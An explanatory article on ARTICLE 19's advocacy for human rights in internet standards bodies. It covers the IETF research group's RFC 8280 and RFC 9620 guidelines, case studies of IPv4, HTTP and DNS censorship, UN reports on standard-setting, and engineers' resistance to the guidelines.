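# ARTICLE 19's work on human rights in internet and AI technical standards

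## Why does a free-expression organisation work on technical standards?

ARTICLE 19 is an international human rights organisation based in London. It is named after Article 19 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which protects the right to hold opinions and to seek, receive and share information through any medium and across borders. Its nine regional hubs work on issues including media independence and access to information. Since 2014 its staff have also attended the meetings where engineers write the internet's technical standards, and they later began working on standards for surveillance technology and AI.

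ARTICLE 19 (2023) holds that the rights people have offline also apply online, and online speech depends on equipment and software that follow agreed technical rules. In *Digital rights*, an outline of this part of its work, the organisation objects to the common description of standards bodies as neutral, because they determine what is possible on the internet. It had raised the issue by 2016, when it devoted one of the three parts of a submission to the UN Special Rapporteur on freedom of expression to standards bodies (ARTICLE 19, 2016).

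### Who writes the standards

A technical standard is an agreed way of doing something that others can repeat, roughly as defined in *Human rights and technical standard-setting processes for new and emerging digital technologies* (2023), a report by the UN human rights office (OHCHR). Wi-Fi, Bluetooth and the JPEG image format are all standards, and starting a computer and connecting it to the internet uses hundreds more. A protocol is a standard that sets the rules for how computers exchange data.

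No single authority writes these standards. The bodies that matter most for ARTICLE 19's work differ in who decides, who can take part and what force their standards have. OHCHR describes these differences, as does a later comparison by the ITU secretariat, *Human rights in standards development organizations and other relevant organizations* (2025).

| Body | Who decides | Who can take part | Legal force |
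|---|---|---|---|
| Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF): core internet protocols | Individual participants, by rough consensus (broad agreement without a formal vote) | Anyone; drafts, mailing lists and standards are free to read | None of its own; a protocol succeeds if companies adopt it |
| Internet Research Task Force (IRTF): the IETF's research counterpart | Research groups | Anyone | None; it publishes research, not standards |
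| IEEE: an engineers' association, responsible for Wi-Fi standards and a series on ethics | Experts, by consensus | Formally anyone, though fees and costs favour industry | Voluntary |
| International Telecommunication Union (ITU): a UN agency | Member states, which alone can vote | Companies and universities that pay for limited rights; very few civil-society groups | Voluntary, unless a state writes the standard into law |
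| CEN and CENELEC: European standards bodies | National standards bodies | Experts from those bodies, plus four EU-funded organisations for workers, consumers, the environment and small firms | Voluntary, but following a harmonised standard creates a presumption that a product meets the matching EU law |

Opening a standards body to everyone does not ensure broad participation. Anyone may attend an IETF meeting, but 38.9% of participants came from the United States and 9.7% from China, the second-largest group, according to 2021 figures reproduced by OHCHR. At the ITU, a large company pays 31,800 Swiss francs a year to join the standardisation sector. Universities pay far less, but a state can object to a particular non-state group's membership, and some advocates can take part only by joining a government's delegation, which works only while they agree with that government. ARTICLE 19 has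 done some work on the easier part of this problem by publishing a guide to the IETF for public-interest advocates with the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US digital-rights group. CDT (2023) lists the guide among its recent work.

### From a design choice to a blocked message

The argument for treating such meetings as a human rights matter is that the designs engineers choose there make some uses of a technology possible or cheap. Companies build those designs into every product that has to work with other companies' products, so they reach people who have never heard of the meeting. A government or a company then notices one of these uses and adopts it, even if nobody involved intended the result.

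The best-documented version of the argument is in *Research into Human Rights Protocol Considerations* (2017), usually called RFC 8280 after its number in the Request for Comments series, in which the IETF and IRTF publish their documents. Niels ten Oever, then at ARTICLE 19, and Corinne Cath, then at the Oxford Internet Institute, wrote this non-binding research document for the IRTF's Human Rights Protocol Considerations Research Group (HRPC), which approved it by consensus.

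One of its examples is IPv4, which still carried a sizable majority of internet traffic in 2017. Data crosses the internet in packets, and each IPv4 packet opens with a header that lists the addresses of the sending and receiving machines at fixed positions. Routers need the destination address to forward the packet, and the recipient normally needs the source address to reply. But every network on the way can read both addresses and see which two machines are communicating. The newer IPv6 has the same property. A censor can therefore block a particular conversation by dropping any packet whose pair of addresses is on a list, without affecting other traffic. Encrypting the message does not help, because the censor does not need to read it. Ten Oever and Cath count this kind of blocking among the most common limits on people's ability to communicate, and treat it as a restriction on assembly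 as well as expression.

Ten Oever and Cath point to alternatives to show that networks can work in other ways. HORNET, a research design, builds onion routing into the network itself, so that no single relay can identify both ends of a conversation. Source routing lets senders choose routes they consider safe, though network operators do not regard it as good practice. Tor offers anonymity on top of the existing internet and, as they put it, in spite of IPv4's design. These alternatives show that the visible source address was a choice, but not that engineers had a better option when they settled IPv4 around 1981. Ten Oever and Cath do not compare the systems' costs, and it is far from obvious that any of them could have carried the whole internet at that time.

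The IPv4 example also includes no particular government blocking a particular pair, so HTTP, the protocol of the web, is better evidence that governments exploit such designs. HTTP does not encrypt pages by itself, and its standard never required anyone to add encryption, which ten Oever and Cath give as one reason why encryption came to the web so late. In the meantime, the Syrian government used products from the company Blue Coat to intercept unencrypted traffic and enforce censorship, and the French firm Amesys supplied the Gadhafi government in Libya with equipment that could intercept email and chat across the country. Most web services have since moved to HTTPS, the encrypted version, and OHCHR credits the move with considerable benefits for privacy and security. A different design can therefore make surveillance harder, although some governments slow HTTPS connections down until users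 give up and go back to HTTP.

### Should engineers build rights into protocols?

Someone can accept this whole chain of reasoning and still doubt that engineers should write human rights into their designs. Ten Oever and Cath found five positions on this question in the academic literature. Clark and colleagues and Brown and colleagues disagree most sharply.

Clark and colleagues want designs that permit different outcomes in different places. People with opposed interests will fight over a network whatever its designers do, a conflict they call the "tussle", and flexible designs survive it better than rigid ones. They give three reasons against hard-coding rights: the rights in the Universal Declaration are not absolute, technology is only one of the tools in the fight, and making promises one cannot keep is dangerous. Brown and colleagues reply that some universal values belong in the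 architecture from the start. They argue that designers have a moral duty to consider the effects of their decisions because those decisions shift power between groups, and that the Universal Declaration is the most legitimate list of values available because all UN members have agreed to it.

The central question, as Ten Oever and Cath put it, is whether the internet's architecture should embed one set of values or leave room for several. Clark's case for leaving room is stronger where rights conflict, because weighing one person's privacy against another's freedom to publish takes a court's judgement, which can't be written into a packet header. But when outcomes are settled locally, the strongest party is often a state that wants to censor, a problem that arguments for flexibility tend to obscure.

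The other three positions mostly avoid the choice. Broeders wants governments to treat the internet's backbone, including its core protocols and the domain name system, as a common public good and to keep it intact, without coding social values into it. Berners-Lee and Halpin observe that the list of rights may grow to include internet access, because other rights depend on it, though nobody drafting the Declaration in the 1940s could have foreseen that. If they are right, a protocol built around the existing list would become outdated. Bless and Orwat think it is too early for definite claims, and ask for closer analysis of design choices, more awareness among engineers, and a method for designing technology and institutions together.

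HRPC's position ended up closest to that of Bless and Orwat. In RFC 8280, the group states that hard-coding rights into protocols is complicated and depends on the context, and that nobody can yet say whether it would be wise or even feasible. The group wanted engineers to make such decisions consciously and write down their reasons, which is why its guidelines take the form of questions.

ARTICLE 19's own staff were just as wary of sweeping claims. *On the Politics of Standards* (ten Oever, Sullivan and Andersdotter, 2017), which appeared the same month, October 2017, sets out four views of whether protocols are political. It was an Internet-Draft, a working paper that lapses after six months. Ten Oever and Andersdotter worked at ARTICLE 19 and Sullivan at Oracle. The first view is that technology is neutral and only its use is political. The second is that some protocols have a political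 dimension under some conditions, so each case has to be examined. The third is that a technology, once built, creates requirements of its own, as cars require paved roads and parking lots. The fourth is that all protocols are thoroughly political. The three writers favoured examining individual standards and rejected the blanket statement that standards are political. But they wanted the IETF to take the question seriously, partly because it might otherwise make political decisions unintentionally or leave them to other bodies.

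### Two objections

The most direct academic criticism came from Mueller and Badiei (2019), in *Requiem for a Dream*. They argue that human rights are "primarily a political and institutional accomplishment", and that enthusiasm for securing them through internet architecture oversimplifies how technology and society interact. They draw on their long experience of standards work and on two short case studies where standards and rights disputes overlapped, which they say can falsify some of the claims made for architecture.

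This criticism is partly right. RFC 8280 is cautious about hard-coding rights, but its introduction also entertains the idea that human rights are ingrained in the internet's architecture, which is the kind of statement Mueller and Badiei object to. Cath and Floridi, in an article on the IETF, likewise recommended that standards bodies design with the aim of implementing human rights principles. Some of the evidence that ten Oever and Cath collected also fits the critics' account better than their own. When a US court ordered a registrar to take down the WikiLeaks domain, the security extensions to the domain name system could not prevent it, because policy determines who holds a name. Similarly, governments that throttle HTTPS have made a rights-friendly protocol unusable.

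Ten Oever and Cath never claimed that good protocols are enough. They call connectivity necessary but not sufficient for free expression, and say that technology can never be fully equated with a human right. *The Would-Be Technocracy* (2021), by Badiei and Fidler, argues that protocols do not decide rights on their own and that their effect can only be measured in context. A post on an internet history mailing list quotes the paper as also concluding that protocols do have human rights consequences and that this is "probably uncontroversial". The remaining dispute is over how much of an advocate's limited time belongs in engineering meetings. Ten Oever has since put somewhat more emphasis on institutions. In a later report for the Ford Foundation, *Human Rights Are Not a Bug*, ten Oever examined how companies, governments and others govern the internet, and has called for routine human rights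 impact assessments in running infrastructure as well as designing it.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, objected on different grounds in March 2023. Its *Comments to the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights* argued that standards, unlike laws, are voluntary technical tools, so anyone with a human rights concern should take it to legislators. Its example was a facial recognition standard that Chinese firms proposed at the ITU in 2019, with a database of features that included race and skin colour. ITIF reasoned that even if the ITU had adopted such a standard, the United States or Britain could have declined to use it, leaving companies little reason to follow it. ITIF sees the real problem as the ITU itself, where only governments vote and only members can read the drafts. It says one does not hear of such concerns at the IETF, the IEEE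 or other open, industry-led bodies.

ITIF is right that a standard nobody adopts does no harm. It cites a 2012 ITU standard for deep packet inspection, a technique for examining the contents of traffic, and says it is unclear who uses the standard. But although standards are legally voluntary, conforming to certain ones is often a condition of taking part in international trade and communication, as ten Oever and colleagues had pointed out. A manufacturer may leave the Internet Protocol out of a phone, for example, but the phone will not be able to go online. And Britain's refusal to adopt a standard does not help people in other countries whose governments favour it.

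Leaving the question to legislators also works less well where they have delegated it to standards bodies. States sometimes make standards compulsory or accept conformity as evidence of lawful behaviour. OHCHR warns that laws which leave requirements for standards bodies to specify can move decisions about rights out of public institutions, as may happen with the harmonised standards behind EU law. ITIF's own examples also weaken its argument. It praises the IETF for refusing to consider wiretapping requirements and for classing pervasive monitoring as an attack. An open standards body made those decisions about standards, and they matter only if standards affect people's privacy.

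A fairly modest claim survives both objections. A standard changes what is possible on a network, and what it costs, for everyone who has to interoperate. It does not determine whether anyone uses the capability, or whether a court or parliament stops them. The Association for Progressive Communications, a network of digital-rights groups, took roughly this position in 2023, calling standards "not completely determinative" of how people use or abuse an application but critical to what it can do. On this view, the size of the effect varies a great deal between standards, so each one has to be examined.

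### The UN takes up the question

ITIF and APC were both responding to the UN human rights office (OHCHR). The Human Rights Council had asked the office, in resolution 47/23, to study how standard-setting for new digital technologies relates to human rights. OHCHR held an expert consultation in Geneva in February 2023, invited written contributions, and published its report that year as A/HRC/53/42.

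OHCHR adopted the modest claim almost exactly. It acknowledged that standards are "not deterministic" and that nobody can simply hard-code human rights into them, but concluded that they can create conditions for exercising rights or enable violations. It said that states must not propose or support standards that would probably lead to arbitrary interference with privacy, whether or not those standards are mandatory. Companies' ordinary responsibility to respect human rights also applies when they take part in standard-setting, and standards bodies have their own responsibility to avoid facilitating abuses. OHCHR found that human rights considerations often play only a minor role in practice, and recommended impact assessments, free access to documents, and lower fees or waivers for groups that cannot pay.

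ARTICLE 19's part in this is indirect. OHCHR does not name the organisation, and the submissions it credits in its footnotes come from others, including Derechos Digitales, WITNESS, the European Union and Czechia. It cites RFC 8280 twice, once on the domain name system as a place where websites can be blocked and once as guidance for standard-setting. It also cites a 2022 session at the UN's Internet Governance Forum (IGF). The programme for the IGF's *Open Forum on Technical Standard-Setting and Human Rights* (2022) lists ARTICLE 19's Head of Digital, Mehwish Ansari, as a speaker.

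The standards bodies received the report politely. IETF's *UN Report Calls for New Era for Digital Governance* (2024), an article on its website, called it a "major milestone". OHCHR's *Making technical standards work for humanity* (2025) followed with practical proposals, and in July 2026 OHCHR staff asked an HRPC meeting for comments on draft human rights guidelines. According to their slides, OHCHR's *Technical Standards and Human Rights* (2026), the ITU's standardisation sector was discussing the draft, which builds partly on RFC 8280 and its update, RFC 9620. The draft had 15 screening questions for use before work on a standard begins, once the standard has been drafted, and again before adoption. Eight months before the meeting, the ITU secretariat had reported limited evidence that anyone was putting the existing guidance into practice.

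## What do the human rights guidelines for internet protocols ask engineers to do?

Engineers who follow the guidelines answer a list of questions about their own designs, such as who can read the data, who can change it, and who could use it to block somebody. The guidelines don't specify the right answers. HRPC published the first list in 2017 as part of RFC 8280 and a revised one in 2024 as RFC 9620.

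### How the group began

The idea came up at a boat party that APC organised on the Bosphorus during the 2014 Internet Governance Forum in Istanbul, where three guests discussed human rights and engineering. Niels ten Oever worked at ARTICLE 19. Joana Varon, who was based in Brazil, represented the digital-rights group Coding Rights in the later work. Avri Doria was an engineer who, according to a biography on CircleID, had spent decades developing internet protocols and had chaired the IRTF's research group on routing. The three began with a 2012 paper by Joy Liddicoat and Doria that compared how people make protocols with how they make human rights, and soon asked whether a protocol could itself support or endanger a right.

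By 27 October 2014, Doria, ten Oever and Varon had written *Proposal for research on human rights protocol considerations*. They wanted the IRTF to give protocol authors points to consider about free expression and association, as the earlier RFC 6973 had done for privacy. Their first examples were all favourable to the internet. Mailing lists help people associate, for instance, and domain names in non-Latin scripts serve people who do not write in English. They admitted that most of this had "yet to move beyond speculation and casual conversation".

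Ten Oever and Varon presented the proposal at the IETF's next meeting, in Hawaii, and described the reaction in *Human Rights at the IETF* (Varon and ten Oever, 2015). Dan Harkins worried that the study would politicise protocols, and wanted to keep them as nonpolitical as possible. Another participant answered, to applause, that engineers had to stop pretending their decisions were nonpolitical. Alissa Cooper, an author of the privacy document, and John Levine advised starting with a few specific rights. Richard Barnes warned that people might be irritated to see their technical documents read as political statements, and suggested treating RFCs as a way to learn about the community that wrote them.

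The IRTF listed HRPC as a proposed group on 23 January 2015, with Doria and ten Oever as chairs, according to the group history in the IRTF's *Human Rights Protocol Considerations (hrpc)*. Lars Eggert, then the IRTF's chair, announced the group's formal charter on 30 November in *New Research Group chartered* (Eggert, 2015). The charter gave the group three aims: to expose the relation between protocols and rights, to propose guidelines, and to make engineers and human rights advocates more aware of the subject.

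The group's first major production was a film, *Net of Rights*. In March 2015 ten Oever and Varon interviewed engineers at the IETF 92 meeting in Dallas, and Varon directed the film from the footage. It premiered at IETF 94 that autumn, as Eggert relayed in *Screening film 'Net of Rights' ahead of plenary* (2015), a few weeks before the group received its charter. ARTICLE 19 and Coding Rights released it publicly on 4 March 2016, according to an announcement on an IETF mailing list, *Net of Rights* (2016).

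The film mixed research with campaigning. Ten Oever's *Interview request for IRTF research into human rights and protocols* (2015) invited engineers to take part. Its stated aim was to establish whether protocols and rights were related at all, and it said a short film might also attract people to the new group. By the public launch, ARTICLE 19's *A Net of Rights?* was calling the internet's design "necessarily" intertwined with human rights, a year and a half before the group published its research.

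### From engineers' vocabulary to a questionnaire

Ten Oever and Cath assumed that the words engineers use in their documents show how they understand their work. They and other HRPC members therefore read RFCs and official IETF papers and noted the design principles that kept coming up. They then used BigBang, a program Nick Doty had adapted for the purpose, to count how often those terms appeared. A word count cannot show what an author meant by a term such as "transparency", so they reread the material closely. The results helped them plan interviews, which gave them new terms to count.

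The researchers held more than 30 interviews in Dallas with working group chairs, RFC authors, and current and past members of the boards that oversee the IETF's architecture and standards. The interviews partly addressed the criticism from Hawaii that RFCs alone would not reveal what engineers thought. Interviewees were chosen for their experience and range of opinion, so the interviews can show which views existed in the IETF but not how common each was. Group members also observed working groups, in person and on mailing lists, to see how human rights came up in ordinary work.

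From all this they listed the protocols that seemed relevant to free expression and association, identified their recurring technical concepts, and wrote a shared glossary. Then they made a table matching the concepts to rights. It lists eight concepts for freedom of expression, including connectivity, security, open standards and censorship resistance. It lists only two for the right to equal protection, security and "content agnosticism", which means that a network treats traffic the same way whatever it contains.

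Matching technical concepts to rights was a matter of judgement, and the matches changed between versions. A February 2016 draft, *Human Rights Protocol Considerations Methodology* (Varon, ten Oever and colleagues), put an equals sign between each group of concepts and a right, implying, for example, that connectivity, privacy, security and other concepts added up to free expression. Ten Oever and Cath replaced the equals sign with a column headed "Rights Potentially Impacted" and said that the mapping was not complete. Their table omits an obvious right, privacy, which it lists only as a technical concept that supports other rights, although the questionnaire later in the same document lists it as a right.

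Another weakness is that the interviews, documents and observation all record what people in and around the IETF write, say and do. They show which properties engineers value, but not what happens to users when a protocol lacks them. To show the effects on users, ten Oever and Cath relied on case studies from published research and press reports, including the IPv4 and HTTP cases described earlier.

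The questionnaire has 19 headings, most of them taken from the table, and about 70 questions. Each heading also has an explanation, an example and a list of affected rights. Some questions are narrow enough for an author to answer from the draft, such as whether the protocol works over slow connections or whether a patent would prevent anyone from implementing it in full. Others are very broad. The only question under "outcome transparency" is whether the protocol's effects, including unintended ones, are "fully and easily comprehensible". It is hard to think of a protocol whose author could honestly answer yes. The only question under "anonymity" is whether the author has looked at the privacy guidelines.

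### The Domain Name System, question by question

The Domain Name System (DNS) illustrates the uses and limits of the questions. It turns a name such as example.org into the numerical address a computer needs. The computer sends the name to a resolver, a server often run by the user's internet provider. The resolver starts at the top of a single worldwide tree of servers, follows it down to the ones responsible for that name, and sends back the answer.

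DNS was originally designed without encryption, so anyone running a network between the user and the resolver can see which site the user wants, even if the site uses HTTPS. DNS messages also have a predictable structure, so a device can scan all of them at high speed with little computation and interfere only with requests for names on its list.

Interference takes two main forms. A resolver can give a false answer instead of looking up the real one. Greek internet providers, for example, kept customers from resolving certain names on government orders, and researchers found that the providers blocked more than the law required. Alternatively, a device in the network can watch for a forbidden name and send a forged answer. In China the forged answer arrives before the real one, and the user's computer accepts whichever comes first.

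DNSSEC, a set of security extensions, lets a computer check that an answer comes from the party responsible for the name, and reject the answer if it is forged. But DNSSEC does not encrypt anything, so network operators can still see every query. It doesn't guarantee that the real answer gets through either, so a censored user may learn only that someone has tampered with the lookup. An ordinary computer usually leaves the checking to the resolver, so DNSSEC fails when the resolver itself gives a false answer. It also doesn't help when a court or a registry takes the name away, as in the WikiLeaks case. Ten Oever and Cath added that in 2017 few registrars supported DNSSEC and resolvers did not regularly check it.

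DNS over TLS and the later DNS over HTTPS encrypt queries, which DNSSEC does not do, and so hide them from the networks between the user and the resolver. The resolver can still read the query and return a false answer, so users who distrust their provider's resolver have to choose another. Ten Oever and Cath foresaw an arms race in which censors try to block the alternative resolvers and users look for better-protected ones. They also noted that many people were switching to a few large commercial resolvers. Each of these then handles a large share of lookups, and governments need to pressure fewer companies.

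Ten Oever and Cath discussed the DNS as a case study but did not apply their full questionnaire to it. The matches below apply their questions to the problems they described and include the rights they list under each heading.

| Problem | Heading and question | Rights listed |
|---|---|---|
| Networks can read every lookup | Confidentiality: does the protocol prefer encryption to plain text? | Privacy, security |
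| A device forges or changes an answer | Integrity: can anyone alter the data? Authenticity: can the recipient confirm that it is true? | Expression, privacy, security |
| A user cannot tell that someone has blocked a site | Censorship resistance: does the protocol make restrictions apparent? | Expression, political participation, cultural life, assembly and association |
| A court or registry takes a name away | Decentralization: can the protocol work without a single point of control? | Expression, assembly and association |
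| Lookups move to a few large resolvers | Decentralization: does the protocol create additional central points of control? | Expression, assembly and association |

The questions cover every problem in the table, but HRPC based them partly on cases like this one, so they were bound to fit. This makes the result weaker evidence that the questionnaire works. A better test would be to apply it to a new protocol whose problems nobody had yet seen.

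The last row is also less certain than the others. The designers of an encrypted lookup protocol could truthfully answer that it creates no central point of control, because anyone may run a resolver that uses it. Concentration comes from the choices of users and of companies that make software or run resolvers, so an author who looks only at the draft might miss it. The questionnaire also offers no way to weigh better confidentiality against greater concentration.

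HTTP status code 451, which lets a server tell the browser that a page is unavailable for legal reasons, gave ten Oever and Cath a model for addressing hidden blocking. Some IETF participants called it "political theatre" because software had no obvious use for the information, but the IETF approved it in December 2015, partly because it would help civil society measure censorship. The code works only if whoever blocks the page is willing to admit it, which is unlikely when they use a device that forges DNS answers.

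### What changed in 2024

*Guidelines for Human Rights Protocol and Architecture Considerations* (RFC 9620; Grover and ten Oever, 2024) rewrote the questionnaire and added advice on how to carry out a review. Ten Oever had by then moved to the University of Amsterdam, and Gurshabad Grover gave no affiliation, so the RFC is the work of HRPC and a former ARTICLE 19 employee rather than of ARTICLE 19.

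They describe five methods, which reviewers often combine:

- Going through a draft with the questionnaire gives a known structure that authors can look up for themselves.
- A close reading without the questionnaire, in which the reviewer speculates about how the draft might affect networks or society, is less orderly but can turn up links that the questions miss.
- Interviews with the draft's authors and other experts help the reviewer understand the protocol, and may also win the review a hearing.
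- Interviews with affected people show how a protocol works out in their lives, though it is hard to trace a particular change to a particular protocol.
- Testing running code, in a laboratory or on the internet, can reveal effects that nobody expected from the text.

The interviews with affected people fill a gap in the 2017 research, which consulted engineers about rights that mostly belong to others. However, Grover and ten Oever note that reviewers have more influence early in a protocol's development, and that a review at Last Call, the final round of comments, is less likely to change much. Reviewers can learn the most from affected people and running code once many people are using a protocol, but by then it is usually hardest to change. The two methods that need only a draft can be used early enough, but they rely most on the reviewer's imagination.

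The number of headings rose from 19 to 21, and several of the changes improve the questions. The old heading on content agnosticism was mainly about whether a protocol itself looked at the contents of traffic or favoured some of it. Under the new heading, "content signals", Grover and ten Oever ask whether the protocol leaves anything readable that others could use to discriminate. For example, DNS treats all names alike, but a censor can block a query using only the name visible in it.

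Grover and ten Oever also moved the questions about machines in the middle of the network from "connectivity" to a separate heading, "intermediaries". They distinguish an intermediary, which takes part in an exchange between two other parties and may be invisible to them, from a service, which a user's computer contacts openly. A resolver that the user has chosen is therefore a service, while a device that injects forged answers is an intermediary. Encryption between the endpoints protects against the device but not against a dishonest resolver. Grover and ten Oever acknowledge that this encryption also makes it harder for network operators to inspect traffic.

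"Remedy" is entirely new. Under the UN's principles on business and human rights, states and companies should give victims of abuses access to a remedy. A protocol that identified every sender might help victims find the person responsible, but it would also remove everyone else's anonymity. Grover and ten Oever ask whether a protocol can support remedy without doing disproportionate harm to other people's rights, and they largely answer the question by saying that identifying individuals is "most likely not consistent with human rights". This is one of the few places where they favor one right over another.

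Other revisions are smaller. Authors now have to consider whether their design contains "choke points" that a censor could use, and the guidelines list DNS over HTTPS as a partial defence. The privacy section now includes the right to privacy among the rights affected. Grover and ten Oever dropped the explicit question of whether someone could use a protocol to incriminate its users, leaving a general question about negative consequences for individuals or society to cover it.

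### What the guidelines leave to engineers

Both documents warn that a protocol's design alone isn't enough to judge its impact, and that a full human rights assessment also has to cover how people implement and use the protocol. Even careful answers to the guidelines' questions are therefore only part of an assessment. Ten Oever and Cath put this warning at the start of their questionnaire in 2017, and Grover and ten Oever moved it to the introduction, where readers are more likely to see it.

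Engineers don't have to answer the guidelines' questions, because RFC 9620, like RFC 8280, is non-binding. Grover and ten Oever state that it "is not an IETF product". Neither document requires engineers to add a human rights section to their drafts or explains how to write one. RFC 8280 and RFC 9620 both say they recommend no specific practices, because IETF protocols are too varied for general rules about data or about balancing rights against other design goals.

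The guidelines do give some direct advice. Grover and ten Oever tell designers to avoid adding signals that intermediaries can read unless users clearly benefit, and both documents say that the standards a protocol depends on should be freely available. Under most headings, though, a protocol author can answer every question and leave the design unchanged.

ARTICLE 19's *Internet protocol community has a new tool to respect human rights* welcomed RFC 8280 and quoted ten Oever as saying that the guidelines make "the Internet a more rights respecting environment". The guidelines could affect the internet only if working groups chose to use them.

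## Have the guidelines changed internet standards?

There is little evidence that the guidelines have changed internet standards. The closest study is Cath's *The Technology We Choose to Create*, an ethnography of the human rights advocates who worked at the IETF between 2014 and 2017. From 65 interviews and two years of fieldwork, Cath found that the advocates had limited success in getting engineers to use RFC 8280. *Changing Minds and Machines* (Cath-Speth, 2021), the doctoral thesis from the same research, covers the period up to 2020 and makes the stronger claim that engineers outside the advocacy effort had "barely" used the document.

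Cath and Cath-Speth are the same person, and she co-wrote RFC 8280. She describes herself as a "penholder", closer to a rapporteur than to someone driving the work, and says she kept the role because it let her follow the debate. In the thesis she thanks Niels ten Oever as a former boss and close friend. These ties make the finding of limited uptake more believable, since she had little reason to play down the project's success. Her explanation calls for more caution because it puts most of the blame on the IETF's culture and less on the document she helped to write.

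The guidelines failed despite having an audience. Cath counted a core group of 15 to 30 contributors to HRPC and about 75 active participants in all, roughly a third each from industry, NGOs and universities. HRPC meetings often drew up to 120 people. She first interviewed the most prolific contributors to HRPC's discussions, then asked each to suggest five more people. Her interviews are therefore better evidence of what the arguments were than of how many engineers held each view.

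### Why engineers resisted

Many engineers believed that they could not and should not dictate how people use the technology they design, a belief Cath calls "protocol non-prescriptiveness". On this view, a standard is advice that networks follow so that they can exchange data, and the IETF has no "protocol police" to enforce it. HRPC wrote its guidelines as questions, but many engineers still took them as an attempt to prescribe results.

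The two sides also understood the same words differently. The advocates used "connectivity" to mean that people could reach other people, while many engineers meant that machines could reach other machines and saw a growing network as good in itself. Permissionless innovation means that anyone may build on the internet without asking a central authority, and engineers feared that human rights would bring in such an authority. One told Cath that the subject reminded them of the diplomatic speeches of the ITU. Cath judged that the advocates weren't asking for anything that would seriously restrict innovation, but the association with governments was hard to dispel.

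Engineers and advocates had a similar quarrel over interoperability. The engineers saw it as a voluntary agreement between independent networks, and thought the advocates wanted to decide how and when those networks should connect. To the engineers, openness meant freedom from control, both for machines on the network and for people in the IETF. When an argument broke out over whether protocols were political, one engineer tried to calm it by pointing out that the IETF had followed its open consensus process. That reply did not address how protocols affect people who took no part in the process.

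The disagreement reached the whole IETF in March 2017, seven months before RFC 8280 came out. The Internet Architecture Board, which oversees the IETF's architecture, gave part of a plenary session in Chicago to the subject. According to Marsan's (2017) report in the IETF Journal, ten Oever, then ARTICLE 19's head of digital, conceded that it was difficult to demonstrate a protocol's effect on human rights. But ten Oever argued that the IETF already promoted values such as fairness and decentralised control, and already gave authors guidance on privacy and security. Ten Oever also argued that engineers could not leave ethics entirely to judges, legislators and markets, though these would continue to deal with it too.

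David Clark of MIT, whose "tussle" argument is the main case against hard-coding rights, also wanted the IETF to get involved. Clark's example was the Raven debate of 2000, in which the IETF declined to write standards for wiretapping by law enforcement, and other bodies then wrote them. Clark said the IETF could keep designing for the outcomes it preferred or design protocols that tolerated some it disliked. "You are designing the playing field, not the outcome of the game," Clark told the engineers, but a clever designer can tilt the field toward some outcomes.

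The audience seemed split. Some members doubted that the IETF was the right body for such questions and warned that ethical debates could sidetrack its engineering. Scott Bradner, a longtime participant, recalled that some people in the Raven debate had called government wiretapping a moral sin and others a government's responsibility. He described the debate as "a political discussion masquerading as technology". Harald Alvestrand, a former IETF chair, and Daniel Gillmor of the American Civil Liberties Union thought the organisation had no choice but to take part.

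Raven is evidence against the view that engineers can stay out of these decisions. By declining, the IETF kept wiretapping out of its own protocols but gave up any say in how others designed it. The example supports HRPC less clearly, because the IETF settled the matter without a human rights questionnaire, and a questionnaire would not have resolved whether to refuse or to take part and seek safeguards.

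### Nine tests and a legal objection

Ten Oever asked the plenary for engineers to "road test" the guidelines. Nine engineers answered the chairs' calls for tests, according to Cath-Speth, and all of them found the exercise interesting because it showed them social effects they had not expected. But they concluded that most of the problems arose after a protocol had left the IETF, when others deployed it. Many added that their protocols connected machines, not people. Another engineer told her that a human rights section in one of his drafts would begin "This protocol does not deal with people".

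The engineers' point about deployment applies to the concentration of DNS lookups, but not to IPv4's readable addresses, which are part of the protocol's design. The claim that a protocol deals only with machines is wrong whenever those machines carry people's messages.

A legal objection was harder to deal with. HRPC at first concentrated on freedom of expression and association. Cath-Speth attributes this focus partly to one founder's employer, a free-expression organisation that was evidently ARTICLE 19, and to a US government grant the organisation had received for work on protocols and human rights. Several engineers objected to the group favouring some rights over others, and pressed it to cover all internationally recognised rights. HRPC agreed, and defined human rights by the Universal Declaration and the two main UN covenants.

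Some engineers then used the new definition to argue against the project. They said that international human rights law binds states, and the IETF was not a state. At the time, it was an activity of the Internet Society, a US non-profit, and not a separate legal entity. They also worried that if the IETF accepted duties under human rights law, governments would want a role in running it. The engineers were broadly right that the treaties do not bind the IETF directly, but its participants may still have some responsibility. OHCHR's 2023 report held that the companies among them do.

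### The right to bear arms

The advocates hoped that every RFC would eventually include a section on human rights, as they already do for security. According to Cath-Speth, the first RFC with such a section was RFC 8492, *Secure Password Ciphersuites for Transport Layer Security (TLS)* (Harkins, 2019), published in February 2019. It describes how a computer and a server that share a password can set up an encrypted connection. An eavesdropper cannot use recorded traffic to test guesses at the password, and an attacker who joins the exchange gets one guess per attempt.

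In the three-paragraph human rights section, Harkins notes that many governments class this kind of encryption as a munition, then declares that "the most fundamental of human rights is the right to protect oneself", giving the right to keep and bear arms as an example. Harkins recommends the protocol as a weapon against "criminals, governments, lawyers, etc."

The right to bear arms comes from the US Constitution and is not in the Universal Declaration. Harkins was also the engineer who had warned in Hawaii against politicising protocols, so the passage may be a joke at the group's expense. Cath-Speth sees it as an example of engineers using the human rights work to show that human rights have no place in the IETF.

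Whatever Harkins intended, the human rights section leaves out a privacy question that the protocol raises. A client can send its username protected or unprotected, and anyone watching the connection can read an unprotected one. RFC 8280's questions about confidentiality and privacy cover this kind of choice. Harkins discusses usernames elsewhere in the document, but only as a technical matter.

An author can evidently write such a section without answering any of HRPC's questions. Making the section mandatory would not solve this. Cath-Speth notes that authors often fill the security section, which is already mandatory, with a few empty sentences. A working group or reviewer would have to read the answers and object to bad ones.

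RFC 8492 is an Independent Submission, which means it could be published without the IETF's consensus. No working group had to approve the passage about guns, so the RFC is weaker evidence about the IETF itself than it may seem.

### Citations, reviews and encryption

The IETF's document tracker gives a rough idea of how often authors cite the guidelines. In April 2024, IETF's *References to RFC 8280* listed two RFCs and four active drafts:

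| Document | Subject |
|---|---|
| RFC 9153 | Requirements for identifying drones remotely |
| RFC 9446 | Reflections on the ten years since the Snowden disclosures |
| Draft | HRPC's own revision of the guidelines, which became RFC 9620 that September |
| Draft | Considerations for IP addressing |
| Two drafts | Withholding selected parts of a set of data, and a related data format |

All six cite RFC 8280 for information only, so nobody has to follow it to implement them. The true number is higher, because the tracker's automatically compiled list leaves out lapsed drafts and missed RFC 8492, but it would still be tiny in a series whose numbering had passed 9,500. A citation also doesn't show that anyone changed a design. The drone requirements are the most promising entry, because a system for identifying aircraft can also identify the people who fly them, but the reference alone doesn't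 show whether RFC 8280 influenced the requirements.

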